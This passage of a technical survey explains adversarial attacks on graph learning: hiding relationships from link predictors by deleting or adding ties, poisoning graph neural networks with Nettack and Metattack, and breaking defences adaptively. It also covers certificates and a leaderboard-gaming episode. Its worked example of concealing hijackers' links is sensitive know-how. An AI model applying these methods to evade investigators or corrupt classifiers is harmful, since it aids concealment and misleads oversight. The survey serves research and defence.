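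Under Arena's current rules (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026), a privately tested model's score stays "preliminary" after release until the model has collected enough new votes. The new votes remove the part of the earlier score that was due to luck if they replace the old votes, and dilute it if the site combines the two. They do not remove a real advantage in pleasing voters, so if one of the 27 variants writes in a style that voters prefer, it will keep winning.

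Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4 tuned to appeal to voters, which reached second place. The public version lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style. The site now requires companies that list a model before release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and removes the model if it differs.

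*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that the site showed companies' closed models more often than open models and removed fewer of the closed ones. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve users' experience, and that the biggest laboratories often have several of the best. It also disputed some of the study's claims and defended the integrity of its ranking. The site says it reweights votes so that unequal exposure does not bias the scores. But reweighting does not give every company the same amount of data, and the site shares conversations with the makers of unreleased models to help them improve.

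The researchers asked Arena to keep every tested variant visible and to limit how many a company could submit at once, according to The Decoder. They also asked for fairer exposure and a record of removed models, with reasons. Arena now publishes a list of models it has retired from battles. It still lets every company test multiple variants, shares the results only with that company, and removes the unreleased models from the site afterwards.

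## Hiding a relationship from link prediction

Link prediction estimates from the visible part of a network whether two people are connected. People with a secret relationship may want their pair to rank low in those predictions. Social-media sites use link prediction to suggest friends, and investigators use it to look for undisclosed ties among criminals or terrorists. *Efficient network disintegration under incomplete information* explains that it is often easier to learn who belongs to a terrorist network than who deals with whom. In its experiments, attempts to break up a network worked much better when link prediction had first filled in some of the missing links.

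Leaving a friend off a public list does not hide the friendship, because link prediction can still infer it from the friends the two people share. To hide it, they must also change some of their visible links.

### Similarity scores

Many link predictors give each unconnected pair a similarity score and treat the highest-scoring pairs as probable links. Suppose Anna and Ben know each other but have not declared it. Anna has eight visible contacts and Ben has seven. They share three: Carl (who has two contacts), Dora (five) and Emil (ten).

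The simplest score is the number of common neighbours, which is 3. The Jaccard score divides this by the number of different people that Anna or Ben knows, 8 + 7 − 3 = 12, to give 0.25. Dividing helps because two people with hundreds of contacts each will probably share a few by chance.

The Adamic–Adar score gives more weight to shared friends who have few contacts:

$$\mathrm{AA}(u,v)=\sum_{w\in N(u,v)}\frac{1}{\log d(w)}$$

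Here *N(u,v)* is the set of friends that *u* and *v* share, and *d(w)* is the number of contacts that friend *w* has. A shared friend with many contacts is weak evidence of a tie. With natural logarithms, Carl contributes 1.44, Dora 0.62 and Emil 0.43, for a total of 2.50.

All three scores are local, because they depend only on the two people, their contacts and the number of contacts those people have. The Katz score is global. It counts all the routes between two people through the network, including those that pass through the same person twice:

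$$\mathrm{Katz}(u,v)=\sum_{l=1}^{\infty}\beta^{l}\,n_l(u,v)$$

Here *n_l* is the number of routes with *l* steps, and β is a small positive number that makes longer routes count for less. If β is 0.1, each shared friend adds 0.01 to the score and each three-step route adds 0.001. Two people can therefore have a positive Katz score without sharing any friends.

### Which links to delete

Zhou, Michalak and colleagues (2018), in *Attacking Similarity-Based Link Prediction in Social Networks*, asked which visible links an attacker should delete to make a set of hidden pairs look as dissimilar as possible:

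$$\min_{E_a\subseteq E_Q,\;|E_a|\le k}\;\sum_{(u,v)\in H} w_{uv}\,\mathrm{Sim}(u,v;E_a)$$

*E_Q* is the set of links the analyst can see, *E_a* is the set the attacker deletes, and *k* is the budget. *H* is the set of hidden pairs, and *w_uv* measures how important it is to hide each one. The attacker deletes a link by keeping the analyst from observing it, for example by unfriending someone or not phoning them. This is poisoning because the analyst computes the scores from the altered network.

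If Anna cuts her tie to Carl, her Adamic–Adar score with Ben falls by 58%. If she then cuts her tie to Dora, the total reduction is 83%.

| Score for Anna and Ben | Before | Without Anna's tie to Carl | Also without her tie to Dora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Jaccard | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Adamic–Adar | 2.50 | 1.06 | 0.43 |

A badly chosen cut can make the pair easier to find. If Anna drops someone Ben does not know, the Adamic–Adar score stays the same, but the Jaccard score rises to 3/11, or 0.27, because the shared friends are now a larger share of her friends. If both of them drop Carl, the second cut leaves the Adamic–Adar score unchanged and raises the Jaccard score from 0.17 to 0.18.

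An attacker hiding one pair therefore cuts at most one tie to each shared friend. Under Adamic–Adar, the attacker starts with the friend who has the fewest contacts. Some other scores also depend on how the cuts are divided between the two members of the pair, but *k* cuts can be divided in at most *k* + 1 ways. Zhou and colleagues showed that the best attack on a single pair can be found quickly for all nine local scores they studied.

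### Where the problem becomes hard

When there are several pairs to hide, one cut can help hide more than one of them, and finding the best set of cuts is NP-hard. The proof uses another NP-hard problem, vertex cover, which is to decide whether some set of *k* points in a graph touches every line.

The problem of finding *k* points that touch every line in a graph can be turned into a problem about hiding links. Each point becomes a person, and each line becomes a pair to hide. One more person, the hub, has visible ties to all the others and is the only friend that any hidden pair shares. A pair's score falls to zero only if the hub loses its tie to at least one of the two people. The attacker can therefore bring every score to zero with *k* cuts exactly when some set of *k* points touches every line.

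Hiding the pairs A–B, A–C and A–D, for instance, requires cutting only the hub's tie to A. Hiding A–B, B–C and C–A requires two cuts. A method that always found the best cuts could also solve every vertex cover problem.

Hiding every tie within a group can be easier than hiding an arbitrary selection of ties. Suppose a gang's members want to hide all their ties to one another, and an outsider has visible ties to five of them. He is a shared friend of 10 pairs of members. Cutting his ties one at a time removes him as a shared friend of 4 pairs, then 3, then 2, then 1. The effect of each cut depends only on how many members he still knows. Zhou and colleagues proved that a greedy algorithm is therefore optimal for common neighbours, Adamic–Adar and one similar score, if all the pairs are equally important.

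Under the Katz score, the problem is hard even for one pair. Deleting any link on any route between the two people lowers the score, so the attacker can't limit the search to their shared friends. Among all connected networks of the same people, the score is lowest when everybody forms a single chain with the pair at its ends. Checking whether *k* deletions can leave such a chain means checking for a route that visits every person exactly once, which is also NP-hard.

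This proof assumes the network must stay connected. In the network Zhou and colleagues built for the proof, one member of the hidden pair has a single link, and cutting it would reduce the score to zero. They used the same argument for average commute time, a global score based on how long a random walker takes to get from one person to the other and back.

### What the greedy algorithm guarantees

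A greedy algorithm can still give a result that is provably not too far from the best. Let *F(S)* be the total reduction in similarity from deleting a set of links *S*. The function is submodular if a deletion never achieves more when it comes after additional deletions. Formally, for every set *S* contained in a larger set *T*, and every link *e* outside *T*,

$$F(S\cup\{e\})-F(S)\;\ge\;F(T\cup\{e\})-F(T)$$

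If Ben cuts his tie to Carl first, the pair loses a common neighbour. If Anna has already cut hers, Ben's cut achieves nothing.

Suppose that the best *k* cuts would together reduce the total similarity by 100. Submodularity means that the separate effects of these cuts add up to at least 100, so at least one of them achieves 100/*k* or more on its own. The greedy algorithm picks the most effective cut available, so its first cut does at least as well. The same reasoning applies after each cut to whatever part of the 100 is still missing, so every step closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap. After *k* steps, the gap is at most

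$$100\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{k}$$

With five cuts, the algorithm achieves at least 67% of the best possible reduction. As the number of cuts grows, the guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. The greedy algorithm for choosing links to a web page has the same guarantee for the same reason.

The guarantee applies to the reduction in similarity, not to the similarity that remains. If the best cuts would reduce a total similarity of 100 to zero, the greedy algorithm might leave as much as 37, which could be enough to expose some of the pairs.

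Zhou and colleagues proved the guarantee for common neighbours and Katz. Adamic–Adar is harder to handle when there are several pairs to hide. If Anna drops Dora, Dora has 4 contacts instead of 5, and her weight as a shared friend of any other hidden pair rises from 0.62 to 0.72. For scores like this, they replaced each denominator with a value at least as low as any that *k* deletions could produce. This gives an upper limit on the true similarity, and the 63% guarantee applies only to the reduction in that limit.

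They tested their algorithms on random networks and on a Facebook network of 786 people and 12,291 friendships, with 20 pairs to hide. For local scores, deleting fairly few links greatly reduced the similarity, while deleting the targets' links at random worked poorly. The greedy result was within 20 points of the best possible, with the original similarity set to 100. For Katz and commute time, their algorithms clearly outperformed a simpler rule that removes shared friends regardless of the score.

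### Sinking in the ranking

A low similarity score does not hide a pair if nearly all other pairs score even lower. *How to Hide One's Relationships from Link Prediction Algorithms* (Waniek, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) therefore measured success by rank. Its main measure, the AUC, is the probability that a hidden pair scores higher than a random pair with no link, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every hidden pair ranks above every pair with no link, and 0.5 means the score finds hidden pairs no better than chance.

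Waniek and colleagues also allowed the person to add links. With rank as the measure, this makes the problem NP-hard even for a single hidden pair and a local score. *Attack Tolerance of Link Prediction Algorithms* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, proves this by constructing a network in which the hidden pair has the same score as a number of decoy pairs. Each link the person may add lifts three decoys above the hidden pair. To lower the hidden pair's rank as far as possible with *k* new links, she has to find *k* groups of three that together include every decoy. This is a form of the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

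Since the best solution is impractical to find, the researchers proposed two simple rules. The first, Closed-Triad-Removal (CTR), repeatedly removes the link whose loss affects the most hidden pairs. Suppose Anna wants to hide her ties to Ben and two other people, and Dora knows all three. If Anna drops Dora as a contact, each of the three pairs loses a shared friend. CTR ignores how many contacts each shared friend has, so to hide only Anna's tie to Ben, it might remove her link to Emil first. That would lower the Adamic–Adar score by 17%, compared with 58% for removing her link to Carl.

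Open-Triad-Creation (OTC) adds links. Anna befriends someone Ben doesn't know, preferably someone with many friends who are strangers to her. She now shares a friend with each of these strangers, so the pairs she forms with them rise in the ranking and may overtake the pair of Anna and Ben. The new friend must agree, but Waniek and colleagues cite an estimate that 55% of people on Facebook accept requests from complete strangers. Their own tests allowed new links only to friends of friends.

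### Why removing links worked better

CTR was more effective than OTC throughout the tests. The example of Anna and Ben suggests why. Removing a shared friend lowers their Jaccard score from 0.25 to 0.17, but adding a new friend lowers it only to 0.23. Under common neighbours and Adamic–Adar, a new friend does not change their score, so OTC can work only by raising other pairs above them in the ranking.

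Raising other pairs in the ranking does little to hide a relationship in a large network. The largest network Waniek and colleagues tested had 829,725 links, taken from phone calls among 248,763 customers of a European telephone company. These customers form about 31 billion pairs, so moving even a thousand above the hidden one barely changes its position.

The researchers chose ten customers at random, each with at least nine contacts. For each customer, they tried to hide five sets of three links. They allowed five changes. CTR lowered the hidden links' rank substantially, while OTC had a negligible effect. Alternating between the two rules brought no extra benefit.

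The 2018 version reports a different test on the same network, hiding one link at a time with ten changes. The test used the 1,000 links that each score ranked highest, which should be especially hard to hide. CTR still worked. OTC had no effect on the AUC, but it had some effect on a second measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

To get these results, some customers had to give up most of their visible contacts. Someone with nine contacts who hides three and drops five has only one visible contact left. The earlier version's tests on small networks also allowed many changes. In a network of 64 links among the people behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, up to 40 changes were allowed to hide 10 links.

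Waniek and colleagues found that hiding a relationship was harder in larger random networks and easier in denser ones. Their networks had 200 to 800 people, with an average of 4 to 10 contacts each. A likely reason is that in a large, sparse network like that of the telephone customers, who averaged fewer than seven contacts, two random people almost never share one. A pair that shares even one contact therefore outranks nearly all the others, and removing some of its shared contacts has little effect until none are left. In a small, dense network, many unconnected pairs share several contacts, so a pair that loses one or two can drop behind them.

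Random changes were much less effective than either rule and often made the hidden links more exposed. Someone who changes her contact list without considering who knows whom may therefore make the relationship she wants to hide easier to predict.

### Privacy and criminal concealment

The same calculation can help someone who wants privacy or a gang that wants to avoid arrest, and Zhou and colleagues describe both uses. The meaning of "attack" also depends on whose side one takes. *IGA-LWP* (2026) cites Zheleva and Getoor's argument that link prediction is itself an attack when it exposes sensitive relationships.

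Waniek and colleagues wrote mainly for people who want privacy. They point out that friend suggestions can associate someone with people whose views she rejects, and that earlier research had relied on whoever publishes the network data to protect relationships. CTR lets users protect themselves. On Facebook, for example, Anna could look up which of her friends also know Ben and unfriend some of them.

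The 2018 version demonstrated CTR on the network of the September 11 attackers, aiming to hide the links between Mohamed Atta, one of the ringleaders, and two of the other hijackers who flew the planes. Avoiding two contacts considerably lowered the rank of these links under several scores. This was a retrospective exercise on a network that investigators already knew, and no hijacker is known to have used such a method.

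Both kinds of user face practical limits. Anna may not be able to see Ben's contacts, especially if he is not helping her to hide the relationship. Unfriending also comes too late if the analyst has kept an older copy of the network, so Anna would have to avoid ever creating the link. In the telephone network, that would mean never calling certain people. A gang has stronger reasons to give up such contacts and can also intimidate witnesses, but its members often need to communicate. An analyst may also use personal attributes, such as a shared employer, which deleting links does not change.

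### Checking some links reliably

An analyst who suspects manipulation can verify some of the links. In *Adversarial Robustness of Similarity-Based Link Prediction*, Zhou, Michalak and Vorobeychik (2019) considered an investigator who builds a network by asking whether particular pairs of people know each other. The attacker can hide a limited number of real links. The investigator can protect a limited number of answers, for example by interviewing several witnesses or monitoring communications.

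The researchers modelled this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds after seeing it. The investigator first chooses which answers to protect, without knowing which relationship the attacker wants to hide. The attacker sees this choice, then deletes the links whose removal best hides that relationship. The investigator predicts that a link exists if its similarity score reaches a fixed threshold, and wants to make as few errors as possible over a list of pairs.

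Protecting only one tie can increase the investigator's error. Suppose X and Y want to hide their relationship and share one associate, Z. They can hide either X's tie to Z or Y's. Both choices lower the similarity of X and Y equally, but they affect the other pairs on the investigator's list differently. Hiding X's tie adds 2 to the investigator's total error, and hiding Y's adds 5. In the model, an attacker with equally good options picks the one that is better for the investigator, so the attacker hides X's tie and adds 2. If the investigator protects only X's tie, the attacker has to hide Y's, which adds 5. Protecting both ties prevents any added error.

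An attack can also help the investigator by accident, so the game is not zero-sum. Deleting a link may lower the score of two people who really are strangers, preventing a false prediction about them.

Finding the best set of answers to protect is NP-hard, so the researchers used approximations that treat the damage from each deletion as independent of the others. One approximation simulates many possible attacks, adds up the damage from deleting each vulnerable link, and protects the links with the highest totals.

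They tested it on random networks and on samples of 500 Facebook pages, where a link means one page likes another. Attacks did the most harm when they targeted well-connected pages that the analyst was also studying. In one set of pages about television shows, such attacks raised the analyst's total error under common neighbours by 23.5%. Zhou and colleagues measured a defence by the share of this increase it prevents. If an attack raises the error from 100 to 124 and the defence brings it back to 106, it has prevented 75% of the damage. They report that protecting a small proportion of the answers prevented most of the damage, but that protecting more links at random sometimes made predictions worse.

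The defence simulates attacks based on a guess about which relationships people want to hide, so it depends on that guess being reasonable. It also costs money and intrudes on the people it investigates, some of whom may only be keeping a friendship private.

### Predictors that learn from the network

Similarity scores are fixed formulas, so Anna can work out by hand which friend to drop. Newer predictors learn from the network what connected people have in common, which makes the effect of deleting a single link harder to foresee. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues knew of no attacks designed specifically for these predictors. Several now exist, and most closely resemble the gradient attacks on trained graph models.

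*Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) attacks the variational graph auto-encoder. This model learns a list of numbers for each person and predicts a link when two people's lists match well. The attacker alters the network before training, which makes this another bilevel problem. The paper reports that small changes, which it calls unnoticeable, reduced the model's accuracy. *IGA-LWP*, published in January 2026, uses repeated gradient steps to attack models that predict the strength of a link, such as how often two people phone each other. It notes that attacks on this type of prediction have received much less attention.

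These attacks aim to make a predictor less accurate overall. Someone who wants to hide one relationship has a narrower goal, and a predictor could lose much of its accuracy and still find that relationship.

An attacker can also use link prediction to create relationships. In *LiSA*, Zhang, Dai and Yoshioka (2025) add a small group of fake accounts with no links to anyone else in the network. They design the group so that a trained recommender suggests its members as friends to chosen users. When users accept the suggestions, the new links cause a second model, which sorts users into categories, to make mistakes. The attacker designs the group using one surrogate model for the recommender and another for the classifier, and never has to alter an existing link or create one to a real user.

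## Edge changes that mislead graph neural networks

Link prediction estimates who knows whom. Other systems take the links as given and use them to classify the people or documents they connect. A social network might label accounts as real or fake, and a library might sort papers by topic. In both cases, people have labelled some of the nodes (the accounts or papers), and a program has to label the rest. A graph neural network (GNN) does this using each node's features, such as the words in a paper's abstract, and the features of its neighbours.

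Linked nodes often belong to the same class, so a graph neural network can usually classify a node more accurately by using its neighbours. This also means an attacker can change the node's predicted label by changing its links.

### Averaging over neighbours

The best-known design is the graph convolutional network (GCN). Each of its layers combines a node's numbers with those of its neighbours:

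$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(\hat A\, H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\big)$$

*H⁽ˡ⁾* contains the numbers for every node at layer *l*, starting with the features *X*. *W⁽ˡ⁾* contains the trained weights, and σ is a simple function, usually one that sets negative values to zero. The matrix *Â* averages each node's numbers with its neighbours'. Its entry for two linked nodes *u* and *v* is 1/√(*d̃_u d̃_v*), where *d̃* is a node's number of links plus one, because each node counts as its own neighbour. A neighbour whose only link is to *u* therefore counts five times as much as one with 49 links. After two layers, a node's output depends on everything within two steps of it.

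A plain average is enough to show the weakness. Suppose a positive average means class A and a negative one means class B. A node of value +1 has three neighbours, also of value +1. If an attacker links it to *k* nodes of value −1, the average becomes

$$\frac{4-k}{4+k}$$

Four added links bring the average to zero, and the fifth makes it negative. A node with a single +1 neighbour changes sign after three added links, and a node with *d* such neighbours changes sign after *d* + 2. Deleting a link to a +1 neighbour lowers the total by as much as adding a link to a −1 node, so deletions don't reduce the number of changes needed.

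A trained network can be easier to mislead because its values vary in size. For example, adding one link to a node with a value of −5 would change the first node's average from 1 to −0.2.

### Nettack

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) presented the first attack on graph neural networks in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. Their method, Nettack, is designed to change the label the network assigns to one chosen node. The network trains on the whole graph, including the nodes it has yet to label, so altering the graph beforehand also alters the training. The attack is therefore a bilevel problem, in which the attacker must choose changes to the graph while accounting for how the network will train on them.

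Nettack avoids the inner problem by using a surrogate trained once on the unaltered graph. The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without σ, which leaves a linear formula for the scores, *Â²XW*. If *v* is the target and *c₀* its original class, the attacker maximises

$$\max_{c\ne c_0}\,\big[\hat A^2XW\big]_{v,c}-\big[\hat A^2XW\big]_{v,c_0}$$

The surrogate misclassifies the target when this difference is positive. Adding or deleting one link changes only a few entries of *Â²*, so Nettack can quickly calculate the exact effect of every permitted change. It makes the most effective change, recalculates, and repeats until the budget runs out. This greedy algorithm can also change words in the papers' abstracts. A gradient would be less reliable, because it describes the effect of a tiny change, while a link is either present or absent. In the researchers' tests, the gradient sometimes had the wrong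 sign.

A person can't inspect a large graph the way they would a photograph, so Nettack uses a statistical test to decide whether a change is too noticeable. In many networks, most nodes have few links and a few have very many, roughly following a curve called a power law. Nettack fits such curves to the graph before and after a change, and rejects the change if the test finds more than a minimal difference.

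This limit preserves the overall distribution of link counts, but not each node's count, so a target with three links could end up with eight. Someone could also rewire an entire graph without changing the distribution, by repeatedly swapping the endpoints of two links, as Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*.

Nettack adds only words that tend to occur with those already in a paper's abstract. Without this rule, it added "david" to papers on neural networks and "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models.

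Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on two networks of scientific papers, Cora-ML (2,810 papers and 7,981 links) and Citeseer (2,110 papers and 3,757 links), and on PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 links. They chose 40 targets in each of five random splits of the data and allowed *d* + 2 changes for a target with *d* links, which is exactly the number that reverses the plain average. The table shows the share of targets that a GCN still classified correctly after retraining on the altered graph.

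| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Nettack on the target itself | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Fast gradient sign method, adapted to graphs | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Random links to nodes of other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Nettack through five of the target's neighbours | 67% | 62% | 86% |

The attacks in the last row, where the attacker controls some of the target's neighbours but not the target itself, were much weaker. The direct attack also transferred to other models, though less completely to Column Network, which still correctly classified 17% of the targets on Cora-ML and 47% on PolBlogs.

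Even among targets with more than 100 links, only 5% were still classified correctly. But the attacks on them were also allowed more than 100 changes each, so this doesn't show that a few false links can make a GNN misclassify a well-connected node. Direct attacks remained effective even when Nettack had access to only the 10% of Cora-ML nearest the target.

### Metattack

In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) aimed to make a GNN less accurate across the whole graph. They allowed changes to 5% of the links, or 399 links in the Cora-ML graph. That graph has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes, so retraining a network to test each possible change would take far too long.

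Their attack, Metattack, computes a gradient through the training process instead. In each training step, the parameters change by

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,A)$$

where *A* records which nodes have links and α is the step size. The graph affects every step, so the final parameters depend on it through the whole sequence. Metattack runs 100 steps on a surrogate and then works backwards through all of them. This gives, for every pair of nodes at once, an estimate of how changing their link would affect the trained model's errors. Metattack makes the single change with the highest estimate, trains the surrogate again, and repeats. *A* contains only zeros and ones, so these estimates have the same weakness as the gradients that Nettack avoids.

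The attacker doesn't know the correct labels of most nodes. Metattack therefore trains a model to predict them and chooses changes that would make the final model's output differ from those predictions.

Changing 5% of the links raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML, from 28.5% to 34.6% on Citeseer, and from 6.4% to 22.5% on PolBlogs. A simpler attack that deleted random links within classes and added random links between them raised the Cora-ML error only to 18.0%, although it had access to every correct label. On Citeseer, the GCN became less accurate than a basic classifier that ignored the links and used only the papers' words.

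The changed links did their damage during training, when they caused the network to learn the wrong parameters. In a test with 25% of Cora-ML's links changed, a GCN trained on the original graph was 83% accurate on the altered graph, compared with 85% on the original. A GCN trained on the altered graph classified only about half the nodes correctly, even when tested on the original graph.

About 71% of Metattack's changes added links between classes and 15% deleted links within a class, the same kinds of change as in the simpler attack. Zügner and Günnemann could not explain why Metattack's particular choice of links did so much more harm. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* later attacked link predictors using the same kind of gradient, computed through the training process.

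### Defences under adaptive attack

Many researchers then published defences, and most tested them by computing an attack on an undefended GCN and transferring it to the defended model. Similar tests had already misled researchers working on images. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues surveyed 49 defences and designed adaptive attacks on seven, chosen to represent different approaches before they ran any experiments.

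One defence, Jaccard-GCN, deletes links between nodes with few features in common, because earlier attacks tended to add such links. An attacker who knows this can restrict the attack to links the filter will keep. The first working version of that attack took about half an hour to develop.

SVD-GCN was harder to break because it replaces the graph with a simplified approximation that smooths away many isolated changes, and the gradients through this step are unstable. The researchers spent about three days finding a substitute for this step, one that estimates how much of each added link the approximation will keep. Their attack then reduced accuracy on Cora-ML to below 24% by changing only 2% of the links.

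To compare attacks across budgets, Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of changes and measured the area under the curve. For attacks on the whole graph, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores links. These areas were on average 40% smaller under adaptive attacks than under transferred ones. Almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary GCN with settings tuned for robustness.

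Two defences kept some of their advantage in some tests. One, GRAND, trains on randomly altered features. The other replaces the average over neighbours with a kind of median, which limits the effect of extreme values. In the earlier example, adding one neighbour of −5 to the four original values makes the average negative but leaves the median at +1. Adding five neighbours of −1 instead would change the median to −1.

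These were worst-case tests on small citation networks, with an attacker who knew everything about the model. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who know the data but not the model or its defence, in more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks and eight defences. With one changed link per target, the best attack on the Cora citation network made a retrained GCN misclassify 33.5% of the targets. The highest rate against GNNGuard, a defence that filters out links between dissimilar nodes, was 10.3%.

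GNNGuard was also one of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues weakened. A defence that helps against attackers who don't know about it can therefore still fail against those who do. Ngo and colleagues found little difference when they tested an adaptive version of one attack, but they did not test attacks designed for each defence.

Ngo and colleagues also found that the choice of targets can distort the results. Most researchers had followed Nettack's method, which picks targets by the model's confidence or at random and so includes few well-connected nodes. Those nodes are harder to attack with a fixed number of changes. Ngo and colleagues added the nodes with the most and the fewest links to their tests.

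### Graph transformers

Newer models called graph transformers let each node use information from every other node, linked or not. They get information about the links from additional inputs, such as each node's number of links or the length of the shortest path between two nodes. These are whole numbers, so the usual gradient attacks don't work.

*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) replaces these inputs with smooth versions during the search for an attack. If a candidate graph gives a node 3.4 links, the model receives 60% of its learned input for three links and 40% of its input for four. For path lengths, a link with a probability of 0.1 counts as ten steps, so an unlikely link hardly shortens any path. After the search, the original model receives an ordinary graph, in which each link is either present or absent.

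The researchers attacked five kinds of graph transformer with full knowledge of each trained model. Some of the transformers were even more fragile than ordinary GNNs. In fake-news detection tests, where each graph shows how users shared a story, adding nodes and changing 2% of the links could halve a model's accuracy. Adversarial training with these attacks made the transformers much more robust, in some cases more robust than ordinary GNNs.

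### When the correct answer changes too

All these tests assume that the right label stays the same after the attack. That is usually true of a photograph with slightly altered pixels. But a node's right label may change, because its links are part of the evidence about its class, and the usual limits on edge changes let an attacker replace most of that evidence.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues studied this on artificial graphs in which they knew how likely every link was. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes had a 0.63% chance of being linked if they were in the same class and a 0.15% chance if they weren't. Each link from a node to class A therefore multiplies the odds that the node is in A rather than B by about 4.2, and three such links give odds of about 74 to 1. Adding three links to class B brings the odds back to even, and adding a fourth makes B more likely, unless the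 node's features favour A.

An ideal classifier, which is given these probabilities and the labels of the other nodes, should then change its answer. The researchers added links to nodes of the other class and counted how often its answer changed. The columns show how accurately the ideal classifier could label nodes from their features alone.

| Links added to each node | Features alone 68% accurate | 93% accurate | 99% accurate |
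|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| As many as the node already has | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Two more than it already has | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The last row is Nettack's budget. When features are weak, a classifier that resists every change within this budget will give the less likely answer for almost every node. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. They allowed as many changes as a node had links and found that, in one setting, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness to a weak attack and 11.4% of its measured robustness to Nettack. Under strong attacks, the models still ranked in the same order whether or not the researchers corrected for over-robustness.

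Real graphs provide only indirect evidence of over-robustness because nobody knows their ideal classifier. On Cora-ML, a GCN still predicted the same label for half of the papers with a single link after a weak attack had made more than ten edge changes. That looks like over-robustness, but the researchers could not check whether the correct labels had changed.

False links don't change what a paper is about, and a fake account remains fake no matter how many real people accept its requests, so the original labels of these nodes are still correct after the attack. But a classifier that uses only features and links cannot distinguish an attacked node from an honest one with the same features and links. If it gives both kinds of node the attacked node's original label, it will mislabel most of the honest ones. Better protection requires other information, such as which links are trustworthy.

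By definition, the ideal classifier has the highest possible accuracy and no over-robustness. Gosch and colleagues proved that, under this definition of robustness, a classifier can be robust without losing accuracy when it labels a newly added node. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the more accurate models in their tests also tended to be more robust, unlike many image classifiers.

### Certificates from PageRank

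A robustness certificate has to cover every graph the attacker could produce. An attacker who can switch 100 links on or off can produce 2¹⁰⁰ graphs. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) uses the mathematics of PageRank, the score that link farms manipulate, to avoid checking each graph individually.

Their model first computes class scores for each node from its features alone. It then averages these scores over the graph, using personalised PageRank as the weights. In this version, the random surfer always jumps back to the node that the model is classifying, and the weight of every other node is the share of his time he spends there. For two classes, the node's margin is

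$$m=\sum_j \pi_j\,(h_{j,1}-h_{j,2})$$

where *π_j* is the surfer's share of time at node *j*, and *h_{j,1}* and *h_{j,2}* are that node's scores for the two classes. If *m* is positive, class 1 beats class 2.

An attacker wants the surfer to spend more time at nodes that favour class 2, just as a spammer wants the surfer to spend more time on a target page. Because the two problems have the same form, a method for finding the best links for a spammer can also find the links that do the most harm to a classifier.

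Suppose nodes V and U link only to each other, and a third node, W, links only to V. The score differences are +2 for V and +1 for U. With a damping factor of 0.85, the surfer who starts at V spends 54% of the time at V and 46% at U, so V's margin is 1.54. The attacker may add links from V to W and from U to W. In the worst case, the attacker adds both, and the surfer then spends 49% of the time at V, 21% at U and 30% at W. If W's score difference is −3, the margin stays positive at 0.30, and V has a certificate. If W's score difference is −5, the margin falls to −0.30, and the altered graph is a successful attack.

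For larger graphs, Bojchevski and Günnemann start with any permitted set of changes and calculate how much the attacker gains when the surfer reaches each node. They then choose the changes that help the attacker most at each node, up to that node's budget, and repeat both steps until the selection stays the same. The method finds the exact worst case, and in their tests it took a few seconds with 10,000 changeable links. The worst links for a pair of classes are the same for every target, so a graph with seven classes needs at most 49 runs to cover all its nodes.

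A limit on the total number of changes makes the problem much harder, because it then includes the NP-hard problem of choosing the best *k* pages to link to a site. The certificate for this case uses only a lower bound on the margin, so some safe nodes get no certificate, as also happens with deep image classifiers.

In tests, more nodes had certificates when attackers could only delete links than when they could also add them. Lowering the damping factor also increased the number of certified nodes, because the surfer then jumps back to the target more often, which gives the target's own features more weight. This change reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%. Training the model to increase its worst-case margin raised the number of certified nodes by up to around 13%.

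The budgets in these tests favoured nodes with few links. In one setting, a node's budget was one less than its number of links, so the attacker could not change where a node with a single link pointed. The attacker could still change the links of its neighbours and of other nodes, which can also alter its label. The method covers only models whose output is a weighted sum of this kind, which excludes GCNs and graph transformers. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends it to attacks in which adding a link uses more of the budget than deleting one, or the reverse.

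The certificate assumes the model is already trained, so it gives no protection against poisoning. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) presented the first certificates for GNNs against poisoned training data. It used a mathematical description of how very wide networks train to turn the bilevel problem into a single one that standard software can solve. These certificates cover changes to the nodes' features. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) covers false training labels, and cites a case in which one false label reduced GCN accuracy by more than 17% on a small version of Cora-ML. Neither kind of certificate covers changes to links, which Metattack makes.

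### Larger networks and fake accounts

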